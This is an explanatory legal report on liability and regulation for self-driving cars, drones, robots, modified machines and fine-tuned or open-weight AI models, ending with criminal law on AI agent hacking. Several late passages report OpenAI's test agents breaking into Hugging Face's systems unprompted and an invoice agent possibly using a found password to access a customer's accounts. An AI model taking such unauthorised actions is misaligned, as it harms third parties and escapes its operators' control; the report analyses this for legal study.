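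The company would face much more serious consequences if its own tests had shown that the cars missed cyclists at dusk and it had left those results out of its application. Giving the government misleading safety information is an offence with a maximum sentence of five years. The maximum rises to 14 years if the missing information would have revealed a greater risk of a particular kind of dangerous incident, and such an incident kills or seriously injures someone. A company cannot go to prison, but it may have to nominate an employee who is responsible for the information. That employee also commits the offence unless they can prove they took all reasonable precautions. A senior manager who agreed to the deception is guilty too.

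If the car had been an empty taxi, the licensed operator might share the responsibility, for example if a remote assistant had ignored a warning that a sensor was dirty. The transport secretary cannot penalise the self-driving entity for an infraction caused solely by the operator's breach of its licensing duties.

### When the British rules start

No car can legally be in the nurse's position yet, because the government cannot authorise any vehicle until the safety principles take effect. In June 2026 the transport minister Simon Lightwood told Parliament that it would receive the principles for approval in 2027 (Lightwood, 2026, *New consultation on draft statutory statement of safety principles for automated vehicles*). The law firm CMS, in *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*, expects full implementation in the second half of 2027.

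A few parts are starting earlier. From 7 January 2027, new regulations will restrict the marketing of vehicles as self-driving, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK's Self-Driving Regime*. Since 15 May 2026, companies have been able to apply for permits to carry passengers without a driver. The government grants these permits, but a London service also needs the consent of Transport for London, the city's transport authority. The London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) argues that Transport for London should do the licensing itself, as it does for ordinary taxis. The committee was unconvinced that safety results from American cities would carry over to London.

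Uber and the British developer Wayve began carrying paying passengers in London's first robotaxi service on 3 September 2026, without using the new permits. Each car has a licensed driver who stays legally responsible throughout the journey. No operator in London had then completed even the first stage of the permit process, according to *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat* (Popa, 2026).

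A cyclist hit by one of these taxis is worse off than the nurse's victim. The insurer-pays-first rule has been in force since 2021, but it applies only to cars that nobody needs to monitor, and these drivers must be ready to intervene. The cyclist therefore has to prove that the driver was careless, or bring a harder claim against Wayve. The driver may not have been careless if the software swerved half a second before impact.

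### Self-certification and permits in the United States

American manufacturers certify for themselves that their cars meet federal safety standards, and they do not need the federal government's approval before selling them. The standards cover features such as brakes, lights and crash protection, but none of them tests how well software drives.

Federal regulators mostly act after a problem appears. A manufacturer that finds a safety defect must tell the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration within five working days and repair the vehicles for free. The agency can also investigate and order a recall. In December 2025 Waymo recalled about 3,000 robotaxis because some had driven past stopped school buses, and it carried out the recall by updating their software remotely. Austin's school district said it recorded further violations after Waymo first changed the software, which suggests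 that regulators should check that such a repair works and not only that the company has sent it.

The main federal proposal of 2026 was the SELF DRIVE Act, which a House subcommittee approved in February. It would require developers to prepare a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system is safe to use. It would also raise the limit on vehicles sold without some of the ordinary controls, such as a steering wheel, from 2,500 to 90,000 a year for each manufacturer. The bill would override many state rules on how automated vehicles perform, but would not introduce a British-style authorisation.

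The states decide who may operate on their roads. Texas required no special permit for years, but since May 2026 commercial driverless vehicles there have needed state authorisation. California requires one permit from its Department of Motor Vehicles to run driverless cars and another from its utilities regulator to carry paying passengers. A company must also show that it can pay $5 million in damages, through insurance or in another approved way.

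California has shown how quickly a regulator can withdraw permission. On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and knocked her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her, stopped, and then tried to pull over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. On 24 October the Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits, saying that the cars were unsafe and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information by not at first disclosing the dragging. Cruise recalled 950 cars and never ran a driverless taxi service again. Under the British Act, withholding required information like this could be an offence. The 14-year maximum would probably not apply, because Cruise withheld the information after the woman was injured and nobody was later hurt in the same way.

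In September 2025, police in San Bruno, near San Francisco, stopped a Waymo taxi after an illegal U-turn but could not issue a ticket because there was no driver to receive it. Since July 2026, California police have been able to give the company a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance", which the company must pass on to the Department of Motor Vehicles. The notice carries no fine, but the department can consider it when deciding whether to restrict or suspend a permit. In Britain, the transport secretary will be able to impose a penalty for a similar U-turn.

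### Drones

Drone law usually makes a registered operator responsible and sets stricter requirements for riskier flights. The European Union divides flights into three categories. "Open" flights need no individual permission, but the drone must weigh less than 25 kg, stay below 120 metres and remain within the pilot's sight. Operators must register unless the drone is very light and has no camera. For "specific" flights, the operator usually assesses the risks and gets authorisation from the national aviation authority. "Certified" flights, such as those carrying passengers, need a certified aircraft and operator, much as airline flights do. Britain kept a similar system after it left the EU.

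The EU defines an autonomous flight as one in which the pilot cannot intervene, and it does not allow such flights in the open category. If the German supermarket replaced its delivery robot with an autonomous drone, it would therefore need permission before the first delivery. The authority could refuse permission, grant it with conditions or withdraw it later.

In the United States, a commercial drone pilot normally needs a certificate and a registered drone. The existing rule for small commercial drones, Part 107, covers those of up to 55 pounds (25 kg) and requires the pilot to keep the drone in sight. Operators need a waiver or an exemption to fly out of sight. In August 2025, the Federal Aviation Administration proposed a replacement system, Part 108. It would allow routine flights out of sight below 400 feet by drones of up to 1,320 pounds (600 kg) (AIN, *FAA's BVLOS Overhaul Approaches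 Finish Line*, 2026).

Part 108 would move much of the responsibility from the individual pilot to the company. DLA Piper's *FAA proposes comprehensive BVLOS UAS regulatory framework* (2025) lists the company's duties to train staff, keep detailed records, protect systems against hacking and put certain staff through security checks. The company would also need approval for the area where it planned to fly. Knobbe Martens, another law firm, says a company could use larger aircraft and fleets if it obtained a certificate and adopted further safety procedures.

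The FAA's Part 108 rule was still not final on 3 December 2026. Ryan (2026), in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*, reports that a White House office had been reviewing it since 10 July and that the legal deadline was 7 December. An earlier deadline, set by an executive order, passed in April.

One dispute is about which aircraft must give way. The proposal would require crewed aircraft that do not broadcast their position to yield to these drones in some places, though not around airports. This could affect liability as well as safety. If a drone hit an old light aircraft without a transmitter, the drone's operator could argue that the pilot had broken the right-of-way rule and should bear part of the loss. The agency reopened this part of the proposal for public comment in January 2026.

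### Robots and other machinery

The supermarket's delivery robot doesn't fly and is too slow to need approval as a car, so the EU treats it as machinery. The Machinery Regulation, Regulation (EU) 2023/1230, replaces an older directive on 20 January 2027. The manufacturer must assess the risks, keep technical records, put its name and address on the machine and declare that the machine meets the safety requirements. National authorities can order unsafe machines off the market.

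The Regulation has specific requirements for machines with "self-evolving" behaviour, meaning behaviour that develops through learning. The risk assessment must include hazards that could arise as the machine develops in intended ways after sale. The control system must keep the machine within its defined task and movement space, and the machine must be correctable at any time. Where relevant, a supervisor must also be able to stop an autonomous mobile machine remotely.

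In the pensioner's accident, if the manufacturer had defined the robot's movement space as pavements and road crossings, the robot broke these rules when it learned to cut through her garden. A court would then presume the robot defective under the new Product Liability Directive. If the defined space was instead anywhere between the shop and the customer's door, the manufacturer would have to explain in its risk assessment why gardens were safe.

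The Regulation also requires that data on the decisions of software that performs a safety function remain available for a year, and a log of safety software versions for five years after each upload. The decision data is meant for regulators checking the machine, so the pensioner might still need a court order to see it.

Manufacturers can assess most machines themselves, but an independent body must assess any self-learning system that performs a safety function, such as detecting people in the robot's path. Software that only learns faster routes might not need this independent assessment, even though a faster route caused the accident. It is also unclear how far the rule covers a model that learned during development and no longer changes in use.

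Under the AI Act as passed in 2024, a safety system of this kind would also have been a high-risk AI system, and its manufacturer would have had to comply with both laws. Amendments agreed in 2026 largely remove this overlap by making the Machinery Regulation the main law for such machines. The European Commission can add AI requirements to the regulation, and until it does, manufacturers will not know everything they will have to comply with.

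Great Britain still uses its 2008 machinery regulations, which are based on the older EU directive and do not mention self-learning behaviour. A 2025 law lets ministers update them. Employers must also provide safe equipment for their workers. The United States has no general approval system for robots. Federal workplace law requires employers to deal with serious recognised hazards, the consumer product regulator can seek recalls of household robots, and most detailed robot standards are voluntary. Many states that allow delivery robots on pavements require the operator to carry liability insurance, often at least $100,000, which might not cover hospital treatment for a broken hip.

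### What software agents lack

The wholesaler's invoice agent needs none of these permissions, although it can do more financial damage than a delivery robot.

| System | Who answers to the regulator | Permission before use | Compulsory liability insurance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-driving car in Britain, from 2027 | Self-driving entity, and a licensed operator if nobody is in charge | Government authorisation | Yes |
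| Driverless taxi in California | Permit holder | State permits | Insurance or other proof of $5 million |
| Delivery drone flying out of sight in the EU | Registered operator | Usually national authorisation | Yes above 20 kg, otherwise depends on the country |
| Delivery drone flying out of sight in the US | Operator | Waiver or exemption | No general federal rule |
| Delivery robot in the EU | Manufacturer | Independent assessment of some self-learning safety systems | No EU-wide rule for slow robots |
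| Wholesaler's invoice agent | No designated company | None | None |

An authorisation for the invoice agent could work like one for a car. It could allow the agent to use the wholesaler's own mailbox and accounts and forbid it to log in anywhere else. General-purpose agents would be much harder to authorise, because an examiner cannot list everything a careful assistant might have to do, as they can for a careful driver.

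Regulators could at least require permission for dangerous tests. OpenAI needed nobody's approval to restart its tests in July 2026, a few days before its agents broke into Hugging Face. By contrast, a British developer would need a permit to test a car with nobody in it on a public road, and Cruise lost its permits 22 days after one crash.

Compulsory insurance would be easier to copy for software agents, since many businesses already buy cover against hacking. But the 2018 Act makes motor insurers pay first only for death, injury and damage to property, so the same rule might not cover the customer's corrupted ledger.

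## Deciding who answers for a modified system

A permit or a safety assessment covers a machine as its maker built it. If someone later changes the machine and it hurts a person, a court may have to choose between the maker, whoever changed it and whoever was using it.

Suppose a courier firm in Cologne owns a delivery drone whose software keeps it below a set height and out of areas closed to drones. In 2027 the firm replaces the control software with a version that has neither limit, and sells the drone to a caterer. The caterer flies it over a street festival where the city has banned drones. The drone clips a lamp post, falls on a spectator and breaks her shoulder.

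The caterer, as the drone's keeper, is the easiest person for the injured spectator to sue. German law requires the keeper of an aircraft, including a drone, to compensate people the aircraft injures, up to a fixed limit, even without proof that the keeper was careless. If the caterer cannot pay, the spectator will seek compensation from the courier firm and the drone's maker.

### The European test

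Under the European Union's Product Liability Directive (*Directive (EU) 2024/2853*, 2024), anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, and then supplies it or puts it into service, counts as its manufacturer. Product safety rules may define which changes are substantial. Where they set no threshold, a substantial change must alter the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer's initial risk assessment did not foresee. It must also create a new hazard, change the nature of the hazard or increase the risk.

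EU drone rules do not appear to set a threshold, so this general test probably applies. The courier firm's change probably meets it, because the drone can now fly higher and over places where it is more likely to hurt someone. But if the maker wrote in its risk assessment that owners might remove the limits, the firm could argue that the maker foresaw the change, which was therefore not substantial. It would be strange to protect people who tamper with a drone because its maker was thorough, so a court might decide that the test exempts only changes the maker had planned for.

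The spectator also has to prove that the altered drone was defective and that the defect caused her injury. This should be fairly easy, since the original software would have kept the drone away from the festival. It would be harder if the caterer had been flying low over an open park, where neither limit applied. If the drone fell because of a faulty battery, the courier firm can avoid liability by proving that the defect was in a part its change did not affect. Her claim would then be against the maker.

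The rule applies only to people who supply the product in the course of a commercial activity. A courier firm selling old equipment probably does so, but a hobbyist selling one drone through a classified advertisement does not. The spectator would have to prove that the hobbyist was careless. The preamble (European Union, 2024) also protects repairers from liability under the Directive if their work is not a substantial modification.

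The original maker cannot use the defence that the defect arose after the sale if it authorised or consented to the change. According to the preamble, a maker does not consent to an added component merely by making the addition technically possible or by failing to prohibit it.

A substantially modified product counts as a new product when someone supplies it again. The new Directive would therefore cover the courier firm's altered drone even if the maker had first sold it in 2024, and a new ten-year period for claims would begin. A claim against the maker would still fall under the old rules.

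### Altered machinery

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), excludes transport by air, so it does not cover the drone. If the courier firm had instead removed the limits on a delivery robot, the regulation would apply from January 2027.

Its definition of a substantial modification is narrower. The manufacturer must not have foreseen or planned the change, and the change must create a new hazard or increase a risk. The machine must also need either new protective devices that require changes to its safety control system, or extra measures to keep it stable and strong. A robot that can now travel twice as fast probably needs sensors that detect people further away, so this change would count. A robot that can now enter gardens may not need any new device, since the obvious remedy is to restore the old limit.

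The difference also affects injured people, because the Product Liability Directive uses the machinery definition for machines. The same change could make the courier firm the manufacturer of a drone but not of a robot.

Whoever makes a substantial modification takes on the manufacturer's duties for the altered machine. A private owner who alters a machine for personal use is exempt from these duties. The exemption probably would not cover an owner who altered the machine to sell it.

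### New York and New Mexico

American states disagree about whether a maker should be liable for harm caused by a change it could have foreseen. In *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice* (1980), an employer had cut a hole in the safety gate of a plastic-moulding machine, which then injured a worker's hand. New York's highest court rejected the worker's claim against the maker, although the maker knew what its customer was doing to the gate. The court held that a maker must sell a safe machine but does not have to design one that nobody can abuse.

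A later modification excuses the maker only if the machine was safe when sold, as Judge Abdus-Salaam explained in *Hoover v New Holland N. Am., Inc* (2014). A farmer had removed a broken plastic shield from a post-hole digger and had not replaced it. The digger caught a 16-year-old girl's jacket and severed her arm. A jury awarded about $8.8 million, assigning 30% of the responsibility to the farmer and 67% to three companies that made, distributed or sold the machine. The court upheld the verdict because the jury could find that a shield which broke in ordinary use was badly designed. A dissenting judge blamed the farmer, who could have fitted a new shield for $40 in half an hour.

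A federal court applied the New York rule to the case of a butcher's apprentice who lost an arm in a meat grinder. His colleagues had removed the guard to work faster. Winston & Strawn's *Second Circuit Upholds Dismissal in Meat Grinder Injury Case* (2024) explains that he lost the case because the grinder was safe with its guard on and there was no evidence that the maker meant people to use it without one.

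In New Mexico, Juan Chairez died after the exposed flywheel of a rock crusher broke his leg. Someone had cut away the flywheel's metal shield and added a step beside it, apparently to make it easier to clear jams. Chief Judge Fry held in *Chairez v. James Hamilton Constr. Co* (2009) that a maker can be strictly liable for a substantially altered product if the alteration was reasonably foreseeable. A jury would have to decide whether this alteration was foreseeable. Most states take a similar view, according to a legal treatise Fry quotes. Some states make any alteration a complete defence, and others treat it as one factor in dividing fault.

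If the festival had been in Albuquerque, the spectator could argue that the maker should have expected owners to remove limits that got in the way of profitable deliveries. In Buffalo this argument would fail, and she would have to show that the limits were defective when the maker sold the drone. In either state, the courier firm would probably be liable only for carelessness, because strict liability generally applies to businesses that regularly sell such products. She would have a good case against the firm if it never told the caterer that the limits were gone.

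### British motor insurance

British law has a specific rule on altered software, but only for self-driving cars. Section 4 of the UK Parliament's 2018 Act lets an insurer recover its payment from someone who ignored a safety-critical update or changed the software in a way the policy prohibits. The change or the missed update must have directly caused the accident. For missed updates, it is enough that the person should have known they were safety-critical.

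Section 4 works less well after a sale. Suppose an owner removes the software that confines a self-driving car to motorways and sells the car, which then hits a pedestrian in a town. The buyer's insurer pays the pedestrian. It cannot use section 4 against the seller, who is not insured under the buyer's policy, so it would have to prove that the seller was careless. It can recover from the buyer only if the buyer made the change or someone else made it with the buyer's knowledge. A buyer who learned of the change afterwards could argue that it was not made with their knowledge.

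The spectator's claim over the drone would rely on older British law. A 1982 aviation statute, which probably covers drones, makes an aircraft's owner pay for injuries on the ground without proof of carelessness. The 1987 product liability statute has no rule that treats a modifier as a manufacturer, so she would have to prove that the courier firm was careless. The maker could defend itself by proving that the defect did not exist when it supplied the drone.

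Tampering with a self-driving car can also be a crime. Two existing offences have covered software as well as physical parts since 1 January 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Sections 55 and 56 of Automated Vehicles Act entered into force*. The UK Parliament extended the first, tampering with a vehicle's mechanism, to include software in equipment that controls the vehicle's motion. This offence applies only to people without lawful authority or reasonable excuse, so it mainly affects those who tamper with someone else's car. The second, fitting unsuitable parts, is more likely to catch an owner or a garage because Parliament extended it to installing software.

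### Limits that are easy to remove

A maker is more exposed if it left the limits easy to remove, though nowhere does this automatically make it liable.

| Law | Seller who altered the product | Maker, if the limits were hard to remove | Maker, if they were easy to remove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product Liability Directive (drone) | Liable as a manufacturer if the sale was commercial | Probably not liable | Liable if the original drone was less safe than people can expect |
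| Machinery Regulation (robot) | Must certify the altered robot if the change was substantial | No new duties | May have broken its own design duties |
| New York (drone) | Liable if careless | Not liable if the drone was safe when sold | Liable if the limits were badly designed or meant to be optional |
| New Mexico (drone) | Liable if careless | Liable for a defective drone if the change was foreseeable | The same, but the change is easier to foresee |
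| 2018 Act (car) | Insurer can recover if the seller was careless | Insurer probably cannot recover | Insurer can recover if the original car was defective |

In the European drone case, the spectator would argue that the drone was already defective when the maker sold it, because people can expect a safety limit to survive foreseeable misuse. The maker would reply that it sold a safe drone to a professional, who deliberately replaced the software. If the spectator succeeds, the courier firm's part in the accident does not reduce what the maker owes her.

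Her argument would be stronger if the system were a robot. The Machinery Regulation requires makers to protect safety-critical software against deliberate corruption and to ensure that the machine records changes to its software. A robot without these protections would not meet a mandatory safety requirement, so she could probably rely on the presumption that it was defective. The record might also show when the change took place.

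New York makes an exception for products designed to be used without a safety feature. In *Lopez v Precision Papers Inc* (1985), the New York Appellate Division let an injured worker's claim over a forklift continue even though someone had removed the forklift's removable overhead guard. A drone with a menu option for switching off its height limit might fall under the same exception, though its maker would say the option was for operators with permission to fly higher.

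Some drones have no such limits to remove. In January 2025 DJI, the largest drone maker, stopped blocking flights in most restricted areas of the United States and began warning pilots instead. American law does not generally require makers to block these flights. If the courier firm had bought a drone that only gave warnings, its new software would have made much less difference, and the case would be mainly about the caterer's flying.

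### Bans on arming drones and robots

Some modifications are so dangerous that legislators have banned the use of the resulting machine. In the United States, operating a drone with a dangerous weapon attached has been illegal since October 2018 without authorisation from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The FAA's *Drones and Weapons, A Dangerous Mix* (2019) gave the penalty as up to $25,000 for each violation and listed guns, bombs, fireworks and flamethrowers as examples of dangerous weapons. The ban covers flying an armed drone, so a workshop that arms and sells one does not break this rule.

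Some state laws go further. Under Nevada's *NRS 493.106*, arming a drone is a felony even if nobody flies it, and firing the weapon is a more serious felony. The National Agricultural Law Center's *States' Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Laws* shows that North Carolina also punishes possession of an armed drone and that operating one is a felony in Wisconsin.

These laws apply only to aircraft, so they do not prevent anyone from arming a robot that walks or drives. A Massachusetts bill would close this gap. The state's House approved a ban on armed robots almost unanimously (Young, *Mass. House approves ‘weaponized’ drone bill*). The Senate version, *An Act to ensure the responsible use of advanced robotic technologies* (Massachusetts Legislature, 2025), was still with a committee on 30 June 2026. On 20 July, the law firm Mintz (2026) described the legislation as still pending, with the formal session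 due to end on 31 July.

### Software locks and the right to repair

Makers often protect their software with digital locks, and the American Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids people to bypass locks that control access to copyrighted software. The Librarian of Congress decides on exemptions every three years. The current ones, from October 2024, let owners bypass locks to repair consumer devices, and to repair or lawfully modify land vehicles and boats. Researchers may also bypass locks to test the security of lawfully acquired devices, if they act in good faith and take care to avoid harm. None of these exemptions allows anyone to sell tools for bypassing locks.

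The vehicle exemption does not mention aircraft, so a drone owner would have to rely on the exemption for consumer devices, which covers repairs but not new functions. A commercial delivery drone may not be a consumer device. The maker could therefore have a copyright claim against an American courier firm that bypassed a lock to change the software. That claim would not help the injured spectator, because copyright law protects the owner of the code.

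An EU repair directive that took effect in July 2026 bars makers of certain products, such as washing machines and phones, from using software to obstruct repairs without a legitimate reason. Its list of products does not include drones. Legislators have to be careful with software locks, because the kind that stops a courier firm from disabling a drone's height limit may also stop a farmer from fixing a tractor during the harvest.

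The EU's Cyber Resilience Act puts duties on the makers of products that contain software and connect to other devices or networks. It covers many drones and robots, but not aircraft certified under EU aviation law. Since 11 September 2026, makers have had to report a vulnerability within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting it. From 11 December 2027, they must also sell products with secure default settings and no known exploitable vulnerabilities, and fix new ones for a support period, normally at least five years. Fines for the most serious breaches can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

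The Act requires makers to protect programs and settings from changes the user has not authorised. This should make it harder for a stranger to take over the caterer's drone. But the courier firm authorised the change to its own drone, so a maker could comply with the Act and still leave the height limit easy for an owner to remove.

### Why few modifiers face penalties

Official figures suggest that American regulators rarely punish drone operators, let alone people who alter drones. The United States has roughly 800,000 registered drones, but between October 2022 and June 2024 the FAA (2024) proposed penalties against only 27 people, totalling $341,413, or about $12,600 each. The FAA (2026) later reported fines for 18 flights between 2023 and 2025, and action against the licences of eight pilots in 2025. Its examples were mostly flights near crowds, emergencies or restricted areas, and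 none involved an armed or altered drone.

When prosecutors identify the person responsible, they may not need a special law on modified drones. Jason Muzzicato, a Pennsylvania man, used a drone to drop homemade explosives near his former girlfriend's home. In 2020 a federal judge sentenced him to five years in prison for possessing explosives and guns and for flying an unregistered drone.

Home-built machines are harder to control because a regulator may have no manufacturer to inspect. A hobbyist can buy the motors, battery and flight computer from different shops and download control software that volunteers wrote. If the drone hits someone, the motor's maker is liable under the Product Liability Directive only if the motor itself was defective. The volunteers are usually exempt and the hobbyist never sold the drone, so the victim generally has to prove carelessness.

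A regulator can restrict the sale of a finished armed drone more easily than the sale of each part. Controls on parts would also affect many people who do nothing dangerous, since the same motors and computers are used in school projects and farm equipment.

A modifier who sold the machine for cash may be impossible to find. The drone may still carry the original maker's serial number, which leads investigators to the first buyer. The new software may not have kept a log. In the Cologne case, the caterer at least has an invoice from the courier firm. After two or three private sales, the spectator might be able to identify only the maker, who has the best argument that the drone was safe when it left the factory.

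### Fine-tuned models

An AI model is even easier to change than a drone, and an altered copy can be duplicated thousands of times. Under the EU's AI Act, a company that trains an existing model further on its own examples may count as the provider of a new model. The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 set the threshold at further training that uses more than a third of the computing power that went into the original model. This threshold is only indicative, and courts do not have to follow it.

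A common estimate of training compute, in basic calculations, is

compute ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens

where tokens are the short pieces of text that a model processes. Suppose the original model has 70 billion parameters and its developer trained it on 15 trillion tokens. This took about 6.3 × 10²⁴ calculations, so the threshold is 2.1 × 10²⁴. A software firm that fine-tunes the model for debt collection on 10 million tokens uses about 4.2 × 10¹⁸, or one part in 500,000 of the threshold. It would need about 5 trillion tokens to become a provider in this way.

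If the firm cannot find out how much computing power the original developer used, the guidelines instead use a third of the Act's general thresholds, which is about 3.3 × 10²² for an ordinary general-purpose model and 3.3 × 10²⁴ for one with systemic risk, the Act's category for the most capable models. A firm that exceeds the threshold for an ordinary model has to document only its own changes and the new training data.

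The threshold spares small firms a lot of paperwork, but the computing power used to modify a model is a poor measure of how dangerous the change is. A small amount of further training can change how a model responds to harmful requests, while a much larger amount may only add a language, such as Portuguese.

The AI Act's separate rule for high-risk systems does not depend on computing power. A company becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it substantially modifies the system, or if it changes the purpose of another AI system in a way that makes that system high-risk. A recruitment agency that adapts a general chatbot to rank job applicants would therefore take on the provider's duties once those rules apply, even if it did no training.

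Liability for injuries follows yet another test. The preamble to the Product Liability Directive, reproduced in EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2022)495*, treats software developers, including AI system providers, as manufacturers. A firm that fine-tunes a model and sells it can also become a manufacturer if the fine-tuning substantially modifies the model. If no safety rule defines a substantial modification for that product, the courts would look at how the model's performance and risks changed. The firm could therefore owe compensation for an injury even if it used far too little computing power to become a provider under the guidelines.

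### Who answers for altered open-weight models

The developer of an open-weight model cannot recall or update copies other people have downloaded. If someone alters a copy and it causes harm, the developer will usually say that the model was safe when it was released and that the person who altered it is to blame. The drone's maker would say the same about the courier firm.

The European Union's Directive may weaken this defence. It treats a modification as within the manufacturer's control if the manufacturer authorises it, and many open-weight licences expressly allow users to modify the model. An injured person could argue that the developer authorised the altered version and can no longer rely on the defect having arisen later. The person who altered it might then not count as a manufacturer, because that requires a change outside the original manufacturer's control. The developer would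 reply that general permission to modify the model is not consent to a particular dangerous change. According to the preamble, merely allowing for a technical possibility is not consent, but a written licence goes further by expressly permitting changes. Courts will have to settle the question, which does not arise for models that qualify for the Directive's exemption for non-commercial open-source software.

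In the United States, liability for a modified model could depend on the state, if courts there accept that a model is a product. A developer in New York could rely on the rule that protects makers whose customers disable a safety feature. The victim would compare the model to the forklift with the removable guard, because the developer published the model knowing that people would change it. In New Mexico, the victim would argue that the change was foreseeable. Developers who publish instructions for fine-tuning could hardly deny that they expected some changes, though they could still deny that they expected a particular harmful one.

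California's AB 316 bars both developers and modifiers from arguing in their defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously, but does not divide responsibility between them. Srinivasan, writing for the Berkeley Technology Law Journal, describes a similar problem when agents from several companies are involved, because a court may lack the records to work out which company's agent caused the harm.

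People who want developers to answer for altered copies point out that only the developer can test before release how easily others could make a model dangerous, and that the modifier may be anonymous or have no money. The Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*, a model bill for American states, would hold developers responsible unless they proved that the alteration caused the harm and was not reasonably foreseeable. Routine fine-tuning would not excuse them, nor would any change that they should have known the release would enable. Few changes to an open-weight model seem likely to pass this test.

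Opponents reply that such a rule would make it too risky to publish capable models, which many people use for good purposes. Hugging Face, for example, used one to investigate the attack on its systems. A developer may also argue that the modifier could have done the same harm with another company's model. This argument is serious if equally capable open models are available, because the victim of a careless release would then struggle to prove that the release caused the harm. The argument is much weaker if the developer was the first to release a model with a new and dangerous ability.

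## Prosecution and public lawsuits

Someone who strips the safeguards from an open-weight model and tells it to break into a hospital's computers commits an ordinary crime, using the model as a tool. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without anyone telling them to. This makes a prosecution much harder, because the prosecutor has to prove *mens rea*, the state of mind that the offence requires.

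The law distinguishes several states of mind. Suppose a builder drops a brick from a roof and injures a passer-by. He acted intentionally if he aimed at her, knowingly if he was practically certain that the brick would hit someone, and recklessly if he saw a serious risk that it would and dropped it anyway. Hacking offences usually require intention or knowledge, at least for the act of accessing the computer.

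A company can have a guilty mind only through its people. In American federal courts, a company is guilty if an employee commits the offence while doing their job and at least partly for the company's benefit. English law traditionally required one of the company's most senior people to have the guilty mind, but recent legislation extended this to senior managers.

Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a Senate hearing that reports on the Hugging Face incident would read like an indictment and a confession if "OpenAI employee" replaced "AI agent" throughout. *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) quotes him alongside lawyers who are less sure. Ohm's substitution supplies an employee who meant to break in, which a prosecutor lacks.

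### The hacking statutes

The main American hacking law is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, which covers almost any computer connected to the internet. Its basic offence is intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation and obtaining information from it. Other offences cover damage, which includes making data or a system unavailable.

The British equivalent is the Computer Misuse Act 1990. The section 1 offence requires that a person cause a computer to do something "with intent to secure access to any program or data" (quoted in HSF Kramer's *When an AI agent escapes the sandbox*, 2026), knowing that the access is unauthorised. Section 3 covers unauthorised acts that impair a computer.

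| Offence | State of mind required | What a prosecutor would need in the Hugging Face incident |
|---|---|---|
| US: unauthorised access to information | Intent to access without authorisation | Someone at OpenAI who meant the agents to enter Hugging Face's systems |
| US: intentional damage | Knowingly sending code or commands, and intending damage | Someone who knowingly had the attack commands sent and wanted them to do damage |
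| US: reckless damage | Intentional unauthorised access, and recklessness about damage | Someone who meant the agents to get in and ignored the risk of damage |
| UK: section 1 | Intent to secure access, and knowledge that it is unauthorised | Someone who meant the agents to get in and knew they had no permission |
| UK: section 3 | Knowledge that the act is unauthorised, and intent or recklessness about impairment | Someone who knew the agents were acting on other people's computers without permission |

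A British prosecution would also need a significant link with the United Kingdom, and an attack by one American company's agents on another American company may not have one.

Both countries therefore have an offence for which recklessness about the damage is enough, but the defendant must still have intended the access or known that the act was unauthorised. Mishcon de Reya's *OpenAI’s Autonomous AI Intrusion into Hugging Face* (2026) identifies a possible gap in British law and raises the question of whether it should be a crime to recklessly or negligently release a system that can do real harm to computers. EU law has a similar limit, since a 2013 directive requires member states to punish intentional hacking.

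The wholesaler's clerk is probably safe for the same reason. An instruction to chase overdue invoices does not show an intention to enter a customer's accounting system. But if the agent had asked whether it could use the password from the old email, and the clerk had clicked "yes" knowing whose it was, the clerk might well have committed the basic offence in either country. This creates a bad incentive, because asking employees to approve risky actions makes break-ins less likely but exposes those employees to criminal charges.

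The American Act also lets victims sue for compensation and court orders. Above the Law's *OpenAI’s New Model Hacked A Website On Its Own* mentions that Hugging Face had to rebuild machines, replace credentials and hire outside investigators. These costs would easily exceed the $5,000 minimum loss that most such claims require. The victim must still prove a violation of the Act, including the mental element, but only on the balance of probabilities. The Act rules out claims for negligent software design, so it would not be enough for Hugging Face to show that OpenAI built a poor test environment.

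Hacking laws may apply more readily to the victim's response than to the operator's mistake. Hugging Face's staff deliberately retrieved logs from a machine that the agents had taken over. If nobody entitled to give permission had agreed, that would look more like intentional unauthorised access than anything OpenAI's staff are known to have done. Prosecuting Hugging Face's staff would be perverse, but Mishcon de Reya warns that defenders who enter other people's systems depend on prosecutors' discretion. Courts can sometimes give advance approval for removing malicious code.

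### United States v. Morris

The closest precedent is *United States v. Morris* (1991). In the autumn of 1988, Robert Tappan Morris, a computer science graduate student at Cornell University, wrote a worm to show how weak security was on the early internet. A worm is a program that copies itself from one computer to another. Morris's worm entered computers through flaws in email and user-lookup programs, by guessing passwords, and through a feature that let users of one machine access another without a password.

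Morris did not want the worm to slow computers down, because people would then notice it. So before copying itself onto a computer, the worm checked whether a copy was already there. He worried that system administrators would block it by making their computers falsely answer "yes", so he programmed it to copy itself anyway one time in seven. This was much too often, because each computer received far more of these checks than he expected.

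On the evening of 2 November 1988, Morris logged in from Cornell to a computer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and released the worm from there, which hid its origin. As copies accumulated, thousands of computers slowed severely or crashed. He phoned a friend at Harvard that night, and they sent out anonymous instructions for killing the worm, but the network was so clogged that the message arrived too late. Dealing with the worm cost from $200 to more than $53,000 per site.

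A jury convicted Morris under the version of the Act then in force, which made it a crime to access certain computers intentionally without authorisation, prevent their authorised use, and cause a loss of at least $1,000. Morris appealed, arguing that the government also had to prove he intended the damage.

The federal appeals court for the Second Circuit disagreed. It held that "intentionally" applied only to the access, partly because Congress had dropped earlier wording that repeated the mental requirement for the damage. Morris also argued that he had merely exceeded his authority, since he had accounts at several universities. The court rejected this too, because he had used the email and lookup programs to get into computers where he had no account, which was not their intended function. His sentence of three years' probation, 400 hours of community service and a $10,050 fine stood.

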